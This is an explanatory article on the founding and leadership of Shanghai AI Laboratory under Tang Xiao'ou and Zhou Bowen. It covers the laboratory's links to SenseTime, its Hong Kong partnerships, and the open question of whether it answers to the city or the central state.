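# The founding and leadership of Shanghai AI Laboratory

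## How the laboratory was founded and run under Tang Xiao'ou, 2020 to 2023

Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室, SHLAB or PJLab) is a state-backed research institute that develops artificial intelligence and studies its risks. Its researchers build large models, including the InternLM family of language models, and publish tests of how such models behave. The city of Shanghai unveiled the laboratory in July 2020. Tang Xiao'ou, a computer-vision scientist and the founder of the company SenseTime, directed it until his death in December 2023. Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM and the online retailer JD.com, has directed it since 2024. According to *Profile*, a short analysis by the Berlin think tank MERICS, large companies drive AI development in the United States, while in China state-backed laboratories like this one are also among the leaders.

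The head of the laboratory has the title of director (主任), which is an executive post. Tang was also an "executive director" of SenseTime from August 2021, but that title refers to his seat on the company's board.

The laboratory calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute" in a text that China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory* reproduces. A new-type research institution (新型研发机构) is a Chinese category of state-backed institute with more freedom over hiring and money than a traditional academy. Shanghai's science and technology commission (STCSM) gives such institutions long-term funding if they take on strategic tasks. In a later report, STCSM counted 36 of them on the city's register and mentioned new rules for registering them and evaluating their performance. Belonging to the category is therefore not unusual, and any claim to a higher rank rests on the laboratory's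 own description of itself as "national-level".

Tang's laboratory is separate from two other Shanghai institutes of the same kind with nearly the same name. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is also a partner of the laboratory, founded the Shanghai AI Research Institute (SAIRI) with the Minhang district government, the developer Lingang Group and others. SAIRI opened in 2019, a year before the laboratory. Shen (2024) described it as a team of 400 people that mainly incubates companies, including the humanoid-robot maker AgiBot. The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science (SAIS) applies AI to fields such as the life and earth sciences, and has launched a research agent called "Dasheng" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai*, 2026).

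### The unveiling in July 2020

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a yearly gathering of companies, researchers and officials that Shanghai has hosted since 2018. The third one ran from 9 to 11 July 2020, mostly online because of the pandemic. At the opening, Li Qiang, then the city's Communist Party secretary, called AI an important vehicle for scientific cooperation, according to *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 opened* (2020), a notice from SHEITC, the city's commission for industry.

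Gong Zheng, the acting mayor, unveiled the laboratory on the last day of the conference, at a ceremony that was mainly about investment. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020, China Daily) reports that investors and companies, including Baidu and Huawei, signed deals there worth more than 30 billion yuan for eight investment funds and 36 industrial projects. Shine's *Billion dollars result from AI conference* (2020) converts the sum to US$4.3 billion. Officials also launched an industry association, an "empowerment center" in the Zhangjiang district and the Baiyulan Open AI Lab, another institute with a confusingly similar name.

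Ma and Yi (2020) gave Chinese readers much the same account in a Shanghai newspaper the next day, with a single sentence on Gong's part in the ceremony. Like China Daily and Shine, they did not name a head or partner for the laboratory or state its mission. These reports are therefore not evidence that the city presented Tang as director on 11 July.

Tang became director soon afterwards, probably in August. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing in late 2021, SenseTime listed him as head of the "Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center" since August 2020. The company did not explain what this centre was, but it may well be the laboratory under another name. The date falls a month after the unveiling, and Tang's biography in the prospectus does not mention the laboratory, though he had by then been signing agreements as its director for most of a year. The earliest firm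 date for him in the role is January 2021, when he signed for the laboratory in Hong Kong. The city later gave him part of the credit for founding the laboratory. Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime founder Tang Xiao'ou passes away* (2023) says he helped found Shanghai's "city-level AI labs" and often spoke at WAIC openings.

The best source on the other leaders, the partners and the mission is an undated profile of the laboratory on the job site Epicareer, *上海人工智能实验室*. It lists two scientists alongside Tang: Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Chen Jie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It names four universities as strategic partners (Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan, Zhejiang and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, or CUHK) and no companies. The profile probably dates from between 2021 and 2023, since it describes Tang as leading the laboratory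 and CUHK did not sign its agreement until January 2021. It is therefore weak evidence for what the founders had settled in July 2020. It also does not explain how Yao and Chen shared the work with Tang. CUHK named neither of them among the laboratory's representatives at its ceremonies in 2021 and 2022.

The mission in that profile is to build "a world-class AI laboratory", contribute to basic theory and key technologies, and influence industry, healthcare and education. The website of the laboratory's joint institute with CUHK has a more political version. According to IAIRI's *Research*, the laboratory strives to become the core strategic force for national AI research and a source of original theory. Both texts are about scientific strength, and neither mentions AI safety, for which foreign governments and researchers later came to know the laboratory.

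### Why Tang

Shanghai's reasons for choosing Tang have to be inferred, but his career makes them fairly clear. Tang was born in Anshan, in north-eastern China, in 1968, studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and earned a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1996. He joined the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 1998 and founded its Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) in 2001. The group worked on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, and became one of the early centres of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. From 2005 to 2008 Tang worked at Microsoft Research Asia. In 2009 he won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. According to SenseTime's prospectus, this was the first such award to go to Asia.

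Tang and other core members of MMLab started SenseTime in 2014 to sell image-recognition software. By June 2021 it had more than 5,000 employees, about two-thirds of them scientists and engineers, with 40 professors leading the research, and it had sold its city-management software to 119 cities. So by 2020 Tang had already done roughly what Shanghai wanted from him, building a large research organisation around an academic group, though with private money. He also had experience in the public sector, as an associate director of the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, from January 2009, and as a director of HKAI Lab in Hong Kong from 2018.

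He kept these posts when he became the laboratory's director. In late 2021 he was a professor in Hong Kong, an associate director in Shenzhen, an executive director of SenseTime and the director of the laboratory in Shanghai. His job at SenseTime included "driving research partnerships with leading universities and academic institutions", according to the prospectus, and such partnerships were also much of his job at the laboratory.

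### The overlap with SenseTime

Several people besides Tang had ties to both SenseTime and the laboratory. The clearest case is Lin Dahua, a CUHK professor and co-founder of SenseTime. On the day of the unveiling, he took part in another WAIC session, which SenseTime had helped to organise (People's Daily Online, *聚焦传承与发展 “前浪”“后浪”云端论剑全球人工智能未来*, 2020). He became a "leading scientist" at the laboratory in November 2021, according to SenseTime's *Corporate Governance*, which describes the post as a dual appointment. Kai Chen, who wrote his doctorate at MMLab under Lin and another supervisor, was a director at SenseTime and ran research teams there before he moved to the laboratory, where he has led work on several parts of InternLM. OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* lists SenseTime team awards from 2021 and 2023 among the honours of Conghui He, who leads projects at the laboratory. The awards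 suggest that he worked with the company in those years, though the page does not mention a job there.

SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory shared projects as well as people. OpenMMLab is a free collection of computer-vision software that began in 2018 at MMLab, by then a joint laboratory with SenseTime. SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, announced a major upgrade of OpenMMLab at WAIC on 10 July 2020, the day before Gong unveiled the new institute (SenseTime, 2020). Chen later led the project as an employee of Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2021 SenseTime, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CUHK and Shanghai Jiao Tong together presented INTERN, which CUHK describes as a general vision model, meaning one that can handle many different image tasks. Shanghai AI Laboratory kept "Intern" in the names of its later models.

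There is much less evidence about computing power. On 7 July 2020, four days before the unveiling, SenseTime broke ground on a large computing centre in Lingang, a development zone on Shanghai's coast. Qian (2020) reported in *SenseTime Starts Work on New-Generation AI Platform for Shanghai* that the centre would open by the end of 2021 and would supply computing for "city-level AI service applications" as well as for industry. By the time of the prospectus, SenseTime expected to open it in early 2022, with a designed capacity of 3.74 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). This was about three-quarters of the 4.91 exaFLOPS the company would then have in total.

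The dates alone do not show that Shanghai planned the laboratory and this machine together, although a laboratory that trains large models needs one like it. Officials started 17 other industrial projects in Lingang on the same day, and one would expect the city to announce such projects in the week before WAIC and during it. LabIndex's *SenseTime*, an online directory, lists the laboratory among the users of SenseTime's computing clusters but cites no source. The claim is plausible because the laboratory and SenseTime worked closely on models, but it is unproven.

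All this tied the laboratory to SenseTime, a company under American sanctions. In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, so anyone sending them American technology needs a licence. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Covington, 20 of them were government bodies, chiefly police authorities in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, including SenseTime. The listing followed a New York Times report that the Chinese authorities had used SenseTime's face-recognition software to monitor Uyghurs. SenseTime (2019) said it was "deeply disappointed" and that it obeyed the law wherever it operated. SpyLedger, an unofficial tracker, shows the listing as still active.

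SenseTime later argued in its prospectus, citing a legal opinion, that the restrictions covered only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, as Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* explains. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) gives some reason to doubt how separate that subsidiary was. Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents that the company considered important to its business, and between July and 20 August 2021, the day the company filed its prospectus, the copyright notice on its website changed from Beijing SenseTime to Shanghai SenseTime. The 2019 rule could not have named the laboratory, which did not exist yet. Still, Shanghai gave a new public institute to the founder of a company that the US government had blacklisted nine months before the laboratory was unveiled. Either the city did not think this would hurt the laboratory's foreign ties, or it thought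 having Tang was worth the harm.

### How Tang built it: the Hong Kong agreements

On 6 January 2021 Tang, as director of the laboratory, signed a cooperation agreement at CUHK, his employer of 23 years. Rocky Tuan, the university's head, signed for CUHK. The two institutions agreed to recruit researchers, train young people together, connect research with teaching and practical use, and share their results. CUHK said the agreement would serve the "major needs of the country" and the Greater Bay Area, the region made up of Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong. It called the laboratory "a national research unit".

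The agreement led to a joint institute on the university's campus, the CUHK Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Lin Dahua became its director in April 2021. The institute formally opened on 27 September (CUHK, 2021). Hong Kong's secretary for innovation and technology attended the opening, as did the head of Shanghai's science and technology commission and a department director from the central government's Liaison Office in Hong Kong.

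In his speech that day, Tang set out a plan for the whole laboratory, which he called a "new national research institution in AI centred in Shanghai". It was building a network of innovation centres in Beijing, Hangzhou and other large cities through alliances with top universities, and the Hong Kong institute was to be its base in the Greater Bay Area. According to CUHK, the Hong Kong secretary, Alfred Sit, praised SenseTime as the best example of a home-grown start-up. SenseTime was not a party to the agreement, but those present evidently saw it as part of the same subject.

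Two months later Lin received his post at the laboratory in Shanghai. By the end of 2021 he was a professor at the university, director of the joint institute, leading scientist at the laboratory and co-founder of the company. In December 2022 the university and the laboratory signed a new agreement to develop the institute further.

Joint posts were a sensible way for a young laboratory to grow. Good AI researchers were scarce, and a joint post gave the laboratory use of a professor's time, students and reputation without persuading anyone to resign. The laboratory also shared researchers with universities in Shanghai. Weidi Xie, for instance, has been an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong and a "young scientist" at the laboratory at the same time. The drawback is that joint posts make it less clear who owns the work. CUHK announced that the two sides would share achievements, but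 it published no rule for results in which SenseTime also had an interest, and INTERN was such a case within the first year.

### Qiao Yu and the other senior scientists

Tang held posts in three cities and needed deputies, of whom Qiao Yu matters most for the laboratory's later history. CUHK listed Qiao and Wang Yanfeng as "Assistants to Director" at the signing on 19 December 2022, where they appeared alongside Tang. In a Chinese institute this title (主任助理) is a senior management position, not a secretarial one. It is not clear when Qiao received it, or what title he held in 2020 and 2021. In speaker biographies for a 2024 forum, after Tang's death, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) still gave Qiao this title, along with that of leading scientist (领军科学家), which Lin also held. Qiao therefore had both a management post and a scientific one, while Lin's known titles at the laboratory were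 only scientific.

Like Tang, Qiao came from computer vision. His biography, which the organisers printed by mistake under another speaker's name, credits him with several well-known techniques. One is center loss, which trains a face-recognition system to place pictures of the same person close together in its internal representation. Another is a model that recognises actions in a long video from short samples spread across it. The biography lists Huawei, Tencent and SenseTime among the companies using his methods. At that point he had more than 200 papers and over 40 patents.

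He had probably known Tang for years. LabIndex's *Yu Qiao (乔宇)* lists him as a professor at the Shenzhen institute where Tang was an associate director, and as the founder of an offshoot of Tang's MMLab there. The directory cites no source for this, but it is consistent with his biography, which includes a talent award from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a technology prize from Guangdong, Shenzhen's province.

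It is harder to say which of the laboratory's own projects Qiao led under Tang. The directory mentions its vision models, InternVL and InternImage, only as products of the laboratory, and the HKU biography covers techniques and prizes. The leadership of projects is clearer for some of his colleagues. Hongyang Li, another CUHK graduate, built an autonomous driving team at the laboratory in 2021 and led UniAD, a system that handles perception, prediction and planning for a self-driving car within one network. It won the best-paper award at CVPR in 2023, which Tang had won in 2009. Lin was in charge of OpenXLab, the laboratory's open-source programme.

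Tang was still director when he died on 15 December 2023. *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao’ou* (2023), an obituary from his company, SenseTime, gives him two titles in Shanghai, "director of Pujiang Lab" and "director of Shanghai AI Lab", as if they were separate posts.

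## The succession from Tang Xiao'ou to Zhou Bowen

### Tang's death

Tang died at 11:45 p.m. on Friday 15 December 2023, aged 55. SenseTime published an obituary the next day and attributed his death to "health issues". In an online post, the company mentioned an illness "that could not be treated", according to The Standard's *AI scientist founder of China's SenseTime suddenly dies* (2023). SenseTime did not name the illness in either text.

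The known announcements came from SenseTime, which also set up a funeral committee. In *Funeral and Memorial Service for Professor Tang Xiao'ou* (2023), the company invited mourners to a funeral in Shanghai on 19 December and a memorial service at the Hong Kong Science Park. The Shanghai Municipal Government published its own notice on 21 December, but took most of it from the company's obituary. The laboratory may also have issued a statement, but none has been found.

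All these texts mention the directorship as one of Tang's titles, and none names a successor. CPII's *In Honor of the Life and Legacy of Professor Xiaoou Tang (1968-2023)* (2023), a tribute from a Hong Kong research centre that worked closely with SenseTime, also mentions the directorship. Therefore, nobody can have succeeded him before mid-December 2023.

Tang's death also left a gap at SenseTime. He was still an executive director there and was mainly responsible for its research and innovation strategy, according to Caixin's *SenseTime Co-Founder Tang Xiao’ou Dies at 55* (2023). Jiemian's *SenseTime still struggling as founder passes* reported that the company had lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2022, was cutting jobs, and had a market value of HK$42 billion (US$5.4 billion). SenseTime still had its chief executive, Xu Li, a former student of Tang's, but the laboratory had no equally obvious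 second-in-command.

### The months without a named director

No known source identifies who ran the laboratory between Tang's death and Zhou's arrival. The gap lasted about three and a half months if Zhou started on 1 April 2024, the earliest well-supported date. It cannot have lasted much more than six and a half months, because newspapers were calling him director by 4 July.

The laboratory kept working with outside institutions in the meantime. It had started a series of Hong Kong–Shanghai AI forums with the University of Hong Kong (HKU), and the first was held in Shanghai on 6 and 7 December 2023, a week before Tang died. The second was scheduled for 28 and 29 April 2024 in Hong Kong. HKU listed six of the laboratory's researchers in the programme, for sessions on subjects such as AI for science and generative models. The programme doesn't name the speakers for the opening remarks, so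 it doesn't show who represented the laboratory's leadership.

Qiao Yu is the natural guess for an acting director, since he had been one of Tang's assistants and was among the laboratory's best-known scientists. LabIndex's *PJLab* even lists him as the director, but it is not good evidence because it cites no source and two other entries in the same directory contradict it. LabIndex's entry on Qiao calls him only "Lead Scientist", and its *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)* describes Zhou as "taking the helm in 2024" after Tang's death. The mistake may come from Qiao's earlier career, because the directory also describes him as a former director at the Shenzhen institute where he used to work. *PJLab* also wrongly describes the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, a separate institute, as the laboratory's arm for scientific applications.

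The speaker biographies for the April forum are better evidence. HKU still listed Qiao as an assistant director in them, but the text was probably a few years old. Its latest dated prize is from 2021, and it lists about 26,000 citations for Qiao, compared with about 131,000 in LabIndex's undated entry. Qiao could therefore have received a higher post by April 2024 without the biography showing it.

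Even if Qiao's title was current, Wang Yanfeng was also an assistant to the director in December 2022, so one could make the same guess about him. The evidence indicates only that Qiao was a senior manager and scientist under Tang and probably remained one. He is not called director or acting director on any known page from the laboratory or its partners, before or after Zhou's arrival.

### When Zhou took over

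*Bowen Zhou*, from his university, Tsinghua, gives the most exact date, listing him as director and chief scientist of the laboratory from 1 April 2024. The day probably isn't significant, because every job listed starts on the first of a month, including one at IBM in March 2003, which looks like the default of a form that asks for a full date.

The month deserves more trust because other dates in Tsinghua's list match press reports from the time. The list says Zhou joined JD.com in September 2017 and left in November 2021. Pandaily's *JD.com* gives the same month for his arrival, and *Former Head of JD.Com's AI Research Institute Becomes Professor at Tsinghua University* (Xu, 2022) gives the same month for his departure. Tsinghua is also Zhou's employer, and he or his office probably supplied the entry.

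MERICS, by contrast, says Zhou has headed the laboratory "since July". It does not explain the date, but it describes his talk at WAIC, which opened on 4 July 2024, as his "inaugural speech". The most likely explanation is that MERICS counted from his first major public appearance in the role, which can come months after an appointment.

Reports from that day fit an earlier start. Xinmin Evening News (2024), in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信*, covered Zhou's speech to the plenary session and called him director and chief scientist. Zheng (2024), in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*, used both titles in a report on his talk at another of the day's forums. Neither report mentioned that the appointment was new, as at least one might well have done if Zhou had taken over that week. This evidence is modest, since reporters often copy a speaker's titles from the programme, and it does not rule out an appointment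 in the first three days of July.

Zhou is very unlikely to have succeeded Tang in 2023, although some accounts date the change to about then. Tang held the post until the night of 15 December, so Shanghai would have had to appoint a successor within about two weeks, and Tsinghua's date would have to be wrong by at least three months. The 2023 date probably comes from confusing the year of Tang's death with the year of the succession.

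April 2024 is therefore the most likely date, and 4 July 2024 is the latest possible. A notice of appointment from the city or the laboratory would settle the date, but none is known. Without one, any agreement or speech from April, May or June that names Zhou as director would rule out July.

### Zhou's career before the laboratory

Zhou studied electronic information engineering at the University of Science and Technology of China, which Tang had also attended. He took a master's degree at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a doctorate at the University of Colorado. In March 2003 he joined IBM Research in New York State and stayed with the company for more than 14 years, rising from research scientist to director of its AI Foundations Lab. He was also chief scientist of the Watson Group, the division that sold IBM's AI products. Xu describes him as president of the Thomas J. Watson Research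 Center, IBM's research headquarters. This is probably a mistake, because the biographies from his universities mention only the AI Foundations Lab.

At IBM he researched language. His best-known paper, *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017. It describes how a neural network can represent a sentence by calculating several sets of weights over the words, each of which can pick out a different part of the meaning. Later that year, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which also relies on several sets of such weights.

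Zhou's biographies differ on how much credit he should get for this. *ZHOU, Bowen*, from SAIF, a finance school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where he is an affiliate professor, says his work "laid a major foundation" for the Transformer. *Bowen Zhou*, from his Tsinghua research group, TsinghuaC3I, dates from August 2026 or later and says only that the method "anticipated some of the key ideas". The second claim is safer, since the Transformer's main novelty was to build the whole network out of attention. The group counts more than 3,100 citations for the paper and another 5,200 for two papers on automatic summaries, one about systems that write new sentences and one about systems that select sentences from the original.

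In September 2017 Zhou moved to JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, at the invitation of its founder, Richard Liu (Liu Qiangdong). He ran the company's AI research and AI platform department and reported directly to Liu. He was also the founding dean of its AI research institute and built NeuHub, JD's platform for offering its AI tools to others.

In December 2019, JD merged its cloud business with its AI and internet-of-things operations and put Zhou in charge of the new division, as Chen (2019) reported in *JD Group VP Zhou Bowen Adds Leadership of New Tech Committee*. A few days later he also became head of a committee that was to steer the company's technical strategy. Liu had told investors the month before that he expected technical services to be an important source of growth in revenue and profit over the next five years. So Zhou was by then running a business that had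 to earn money. SAIF's biography lists profit and loss as well as research among his responsibilities.

Zhou resigned from JD in November 2021, while its internal system still listed him as president of the cloud and AI division. Pandaily, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that he planned to start an AI company. He founded Frontis.ai (衔远科技) that December, according to Tsinghua.

On 30 May 2022 Tsinghua announced that Zhou had become a tenured professor in its Department of Electronic Engineering. He also directed a centre there for "collaborative and cognitive interaction intelligence", according to an older Tsinghua profile. Both that profile and his SAIF biography list "trustworthy AI" among his research interests. Neither mentions the laboratory, so this interest very probably predates his appointment there, though both are undated and a list entry shows little about how much work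 he had done on it.

### His earlier work for governments

Shanghai officials almost certainly already knew Zhou when the laboratory needed a new director. According to SAIF, he had served on an expert committee that advised the city on its AI strategy. He also belonged to a national expert committee on the governance of "new generation" AI, and advised the city governments of Beijing, Guangzhou and Chengdu on science and technology.

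The biography was written after he joined Tsinghua in May 2022 and almost certainly before he joined the laboratory, since it does not mention the directorship. It does not give the years of his committee service or any example of the advice he gave. City officials probably knew him because he served on the Shanghai committee, but this does not show that they chose him for that reason. He also had national ties, and his ties to Beijing, Guangzhou and Chengdu make him look less like a Shanghai insider than the Shanghai committee alone would suggest.

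Tsinghua's current page also lists Zhou as vice-chairman of the industry ministry's technical committee on AI standards and as a member of a committee under the education ministry. The university gives no starting dates for either role, and he may well have received them because he was director.

### How the two directors compare

Tang spent his career on images and video, while Zhou worked mostly on language. By 2024 large language models had become the centre of AI research, and the laboratory was already building its own, InternLM, so a language specialist was a sensible choice. As far as is known, no official has publicly given this as the reason, and Zhou's experience of managing large organisations would have been enough to justify the appointment.

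Tang was a professor who turned his university group into a company, while Zhou worked for large companies for more than 18 years before becoming a full-time professor. Zhou was not one of Tang's former students or SenseTime colleagues, and the scientists he inherited, such as Qiao and Lin Dahua, had built their careers in computer vision.

Each man had founded an AI company. Tang's company, SenseTime, was six years old when Shanghai unveiled the laboratory, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong while he was director. Zhou's company, Frontis, was little more than two years old when he took over. Tang's role at SenseTime is much better documented than Zhou's at Frontis, because a listed company has to publish its directors' duties.

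Zhou's link with Frontis is public. Zheng's report from WAIC in July 2024 introduced him as both director of the laboratory and founder of Frontis. Tsinghua lists "Founder" as a position he has held since December 2021, and his research group still used the title in August 2026. That month, TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026) named him the laboratory's director and chief scientist without mentioning the company. A founder can use that title for life, so the title alone does not show whether he still manages Frontis, owns part of it or takes any income from it.

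There is no known public rule or statement from the laboratory, Tsinghua or the city on whether a director may run or own a company. Tang was openly an executive director of SenseTime while he led the laboratory, which suggests that Shanghai accepted such arrangements. There is no account in either case of how the laboratory handles a conflict of interest, for example when it buys computing power or decides who may use its research commercially. This was a practical question with SenseTime because the company and the laboratory built models together. The stakes are harder to judge with Frontis because Zhou's present duties and holdings there are not public.

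## Whether the laboratory answers to the city or to the central state

The laboratory calls itself "national-level", yet the acting mayor of Shanghai unveiled it. The government it answers to can presumably replace the director, change the budget and assign research tasks. A foreign institute considering an agreement with the laboratory would also want to know whether it was dealing with the city or the central government.

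The two levels of government overlap. The central Party leadership chooses Shanghai's Party secretary, and the city's departments carry out national programmes. STCSM's summary of AI policy for 2025 lists the national "AI Plus" plan, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, alongside the city's large-model project. So the laboratory could take its broad direction from Beijing and its everyday instructions from Shanghai.

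### The case for each

The view that Shanghai controls the laboratory is inferred from city documents and news reports. Gong unveiled the laboratory at a city event, and the city's notice of Tang's death used the phrase "city-level AI labs". In 2025 the city's science commission and the laboratory jointly called for research proposals. If this view is right, Shanghai owns the laboratory, and "national-level" describes the laboratory's ambitions and standing.

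Under Shanghai's 2022 regulations on the AI industry (*上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例*), the city government leads and plans the industry's development and settles major problems, including those in research. This is weak evidence that the laboratory answers to the city, because the regulations apply to all AI research and business within the city limits, including any central institute or private company.

LabIndex comes closest to saying that the laboratory answers to the central state. It calls the laboratory "a core National Laboratory", which would put it in the top tier of China's state laboratories, but also says that the Shanghai government established it. It cites no source for either claim. CUHK and Tang both described the laboratory as a national institution in 2021, which is better evidence. If the laboratory does belong to the central state, Shanghai only houses and looks after it.

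The national description was still in use in 2026. Fan and Jiang (2026) called the laboratory a "national-level strategic science and technology force" (国家级战略科技力量) in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, an interview for the Shanghai news site The Paper. The phrase is weak evidence of a formal rank, because it comes from the reporters' introduction to a question and officials use similar terms loosely. STCSM's report for 2024 groups national laboratories, state key laboratories and the city's own key laboratories under the heading of strategic forces, so an institute could fit the description and still belong to the city.

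In September 2026 Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, visited the Shanghai Innovation Institute (上海创智学院), a two-year-old school for AI researchers. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, he called it a testing ground for reform that a ministry and the city had built together (部市合作共建). So Shanghai's leaders sometimes say openly that the central government co-founded an institute. No similar statement about Shanghai AI Laboratory is known, which slightly favours the view that it answers to the city. But the lack of one would mean little if the laboratory were part of a national laboratory, because the city's reports do not name national laboratories.

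### Who appoints the director

The best test would be who appoints the laboratory's director. The Communist Party controls senior posts in Chinese public institutions, and each post falls under a particular committee, which appoints and can remove the holder. The director answers chiefly to the city if the Shanghai committee makes the appointment, and to Beijing if a central department does, regardless of who owns the laboratory's building.

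No known document shows whether the city or the central state appointed Tang or Zhou. Tsinghua University gives Zhou's titles and starting date, but not the body that chose him. No known source names the laboratory's Party secretary, who in a Chinese public institution often has as much say over staff as the director. Zhou's earlier work on advisory committees doesn't settle the question, because he had advised both Shanghai and the central government.

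More is known about decisions inside the laboratory. Zhou told Fan and Jiang that researchers in each field choose an academic committee, led by young people, which sets research directions, divides resources and judges results. A separate centre gives extra computing power and staff to risky ideas proposed from the bottom up. Zhou presented this as a break with the usual hierarchy of Chinese institutes, and if it works as described, neither government picks individual projects. Someone above the committees still decides how many resources each one receives.

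### Who pays

There is no known official figure for the laboratory's budget. LabIndex gives an estimate but cites no source, so it is not reliable evidence of who funds the laboratory or how much they provide. The best evidence on its funding is STCSM's description of how Shanghai supports two kinds of institute, national laboratories and new-type research institutions.

In both 2024 and 2025, Shanghai had three national laboratories and two local bases of national laboratories from elsewhere. STCSM's report for 2024 describes the city's role as "entrusted management" (委托管理), meaning that Shanghai manages the laboratories on someone else's behalf. The city gave them steady operating funds and tried out a system in which a laboratory receives a lump sum for research and can spend it on anything except the items on a "negative list". The city also helped their staff get residence permits, housing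 and school places for their children.

STCSM's report for 2025 adds that the city was speeding up work on permanent buildings for the national laboratories and helping them train and hire staff. It also mentions "local matching funds" (地方配套经费) and says that the laboratories have full control of their own budgets. The word "matching" implies that another funder, almost certainly the central government, also pays a share. STCSM does not give the amount of either share.

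New-type institutions have similar freedom in spending. According to STCSM, they receive steady support for three to five years under a negative-list budget. They are supervised differently, however. The city sets milestones for their research, the practical use of their results and their support for industry, and assigns officers to follow their progress. An institution that fails to satisfy the city therefore risks losing its next grant. For a national laboratory, the city mostly supplies money and services, while the laboratory's main tasks come from elsewhere.

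So to tell which kind Shanghai AI Laboratory is, one would need to know where its money comes from and who evaluates the results. Even a full account of its spending would not show this. The laboratory calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute", which combines words from both categories.

The clearest evidence of a financial link with the city is STCSM's call for proposals, *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), issued jointly with the laboratory on 30 April 2025. Its stated aim was to make better use of the laboratory as a platform for innovation. The topics included robots that explore and learn new skills by themselves, models that improve by working with one another, and better reasoning for scientific tasks. For each of the first two topics, the call offered funding for at most two projects, at 500,000 yuan each for a one-year first phase. Applicants had to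 be organisations in Shanghai.

The laboratory was helping the city run one of its research programmes, which is the strongest evidence that it answers to the city. But the grants were small and went to applicants under the programme, so they don't show where the laboratory's own income came from. A national laboratory under the city's care could also have helped run the programme.

### The registered name and Pujiang Laboratory

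The laboratory's registration would probably list its sponsor. Chinese public institutions and non-profit organisations register with a government office, and their entries usually include the body that founded or supervises them. The laboratory is most likely registered as 上海人工智能创新中心, which appears in SenseTime's prospectus as the "Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center".

There is a good argument that this centre and the laboratory are the same body. A company is legally responsible for what it prints in a prospectus, so it has good reason to use registered names. If the two were separate, SenseTime would have left one of its founder's best-known jobs out of his biography.

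This makes the identification likely, but it is still an inference. A registry entry, contract or tender with both names would settle the question, but none is known. The word "Shanghai" in the name may only give the location, so it does not prove city ownership.

Pujiang Laboratory (浦江实验室) is a harder case. On 17 July 2026, Huang (2026) called Zhou the laboratory's chief scientist in *WAIC大咖说*, an interview for National Business Daily. Huang reported that Pujiang Laboratory had worked with 100 scientists from ten fields to test how well AI models do research, and that most of the best models had scored no more than 50 points. In a speech that day, which China Science Daily published as *周伯文：今天的大模型“不知道自己不知道什么”* (2026), Zhou credited the same test to "our Shanghai AI Laboratory".

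It is very unlikely that two separate laboratories each recruited 100 scientists from ten fields for the same purpose and got the same result, so the names refer to the same group of people, at least for this project. According to LabIndex, Pujiang Laboratory is the official name of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's web address, pjlab.org.cn, fits that claim.

SenseTime's obituary of Tang, however, lists the two directorships separately, which suggests two distinct bodies. The simplest way to reconcile this with the events of July 2026 is that one staff works under two names. This arrangement is common in Chinese public life, often because each name gives access to different funds or powers. If so, Tang could have held two titles while doing one job, and Zhou could credit a test to either name.

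If so, Pujiang Laboratory may be one of Shanghai's three national laboratories. STCSM does not name the three, but according to its report for 2025, the national laboratories set up alliances for brain–computer interfaces, new drugs and AI for science. In Huang's interview, Zhou said that Pujiang Laboratory would concentrate on using AI for scientific research. This overlap supports the identification, though a national laboratory in another field could also have led the alliance on AI for science.

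The laboratory most probably has a national identity as Pujiang Laboratory and a city identity as Shanghai AI Laboratory, with largely the same people in both. The central state would set the main tasks and pay part of the cost, while Shanghai would manage the institute from day to day. This fits the evidence better than the alternatives, since a purely municipal laboratory would have little reason to use a second name, and one run directly from Beijing would be less likely to issue calls for proposals with the city's science commission. However, the evidence for Pujiang Laboratory's status is weak, because it consists of an unsourced directory and a match between research fields.

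### What the laboratory's role at WAIC shows

Shanghai runs WAIC together with central ministries. In 2024 the hosts included the foreign ministry, the ministries of science and industry, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency. A prominent place at the conference is therefore a sign of favour from both levels of government, and cannot by itself show which one controls the laboratory.

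The laboratory's part in the conference is less well documented under Tang than under Zhou. Tang often spoke at WAIC openings, but he could equally have been representing SenseTime. Zhou spoke at the plenary session in 2024. The laboratory has also timed important releases for the conference. It presented an enlarged family of Intern models in July 2023, the language model InternLM2.5 in July 2024 and Intern-S1, a model for scientific work, in July 2025.

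In 2026 the laboratory exhibited at the conference and hosted its Science Frontier Forum on 17 July, where Zhou gave his speech. It also launched a research platform there called "Intern Duanyan" (书生·端砚), named after a prized kind of inkstone. According to Fan and Jiang, the platform is meant to take scientists from a hypothesis to a physical experiment, and it replaces a first version from 2025.

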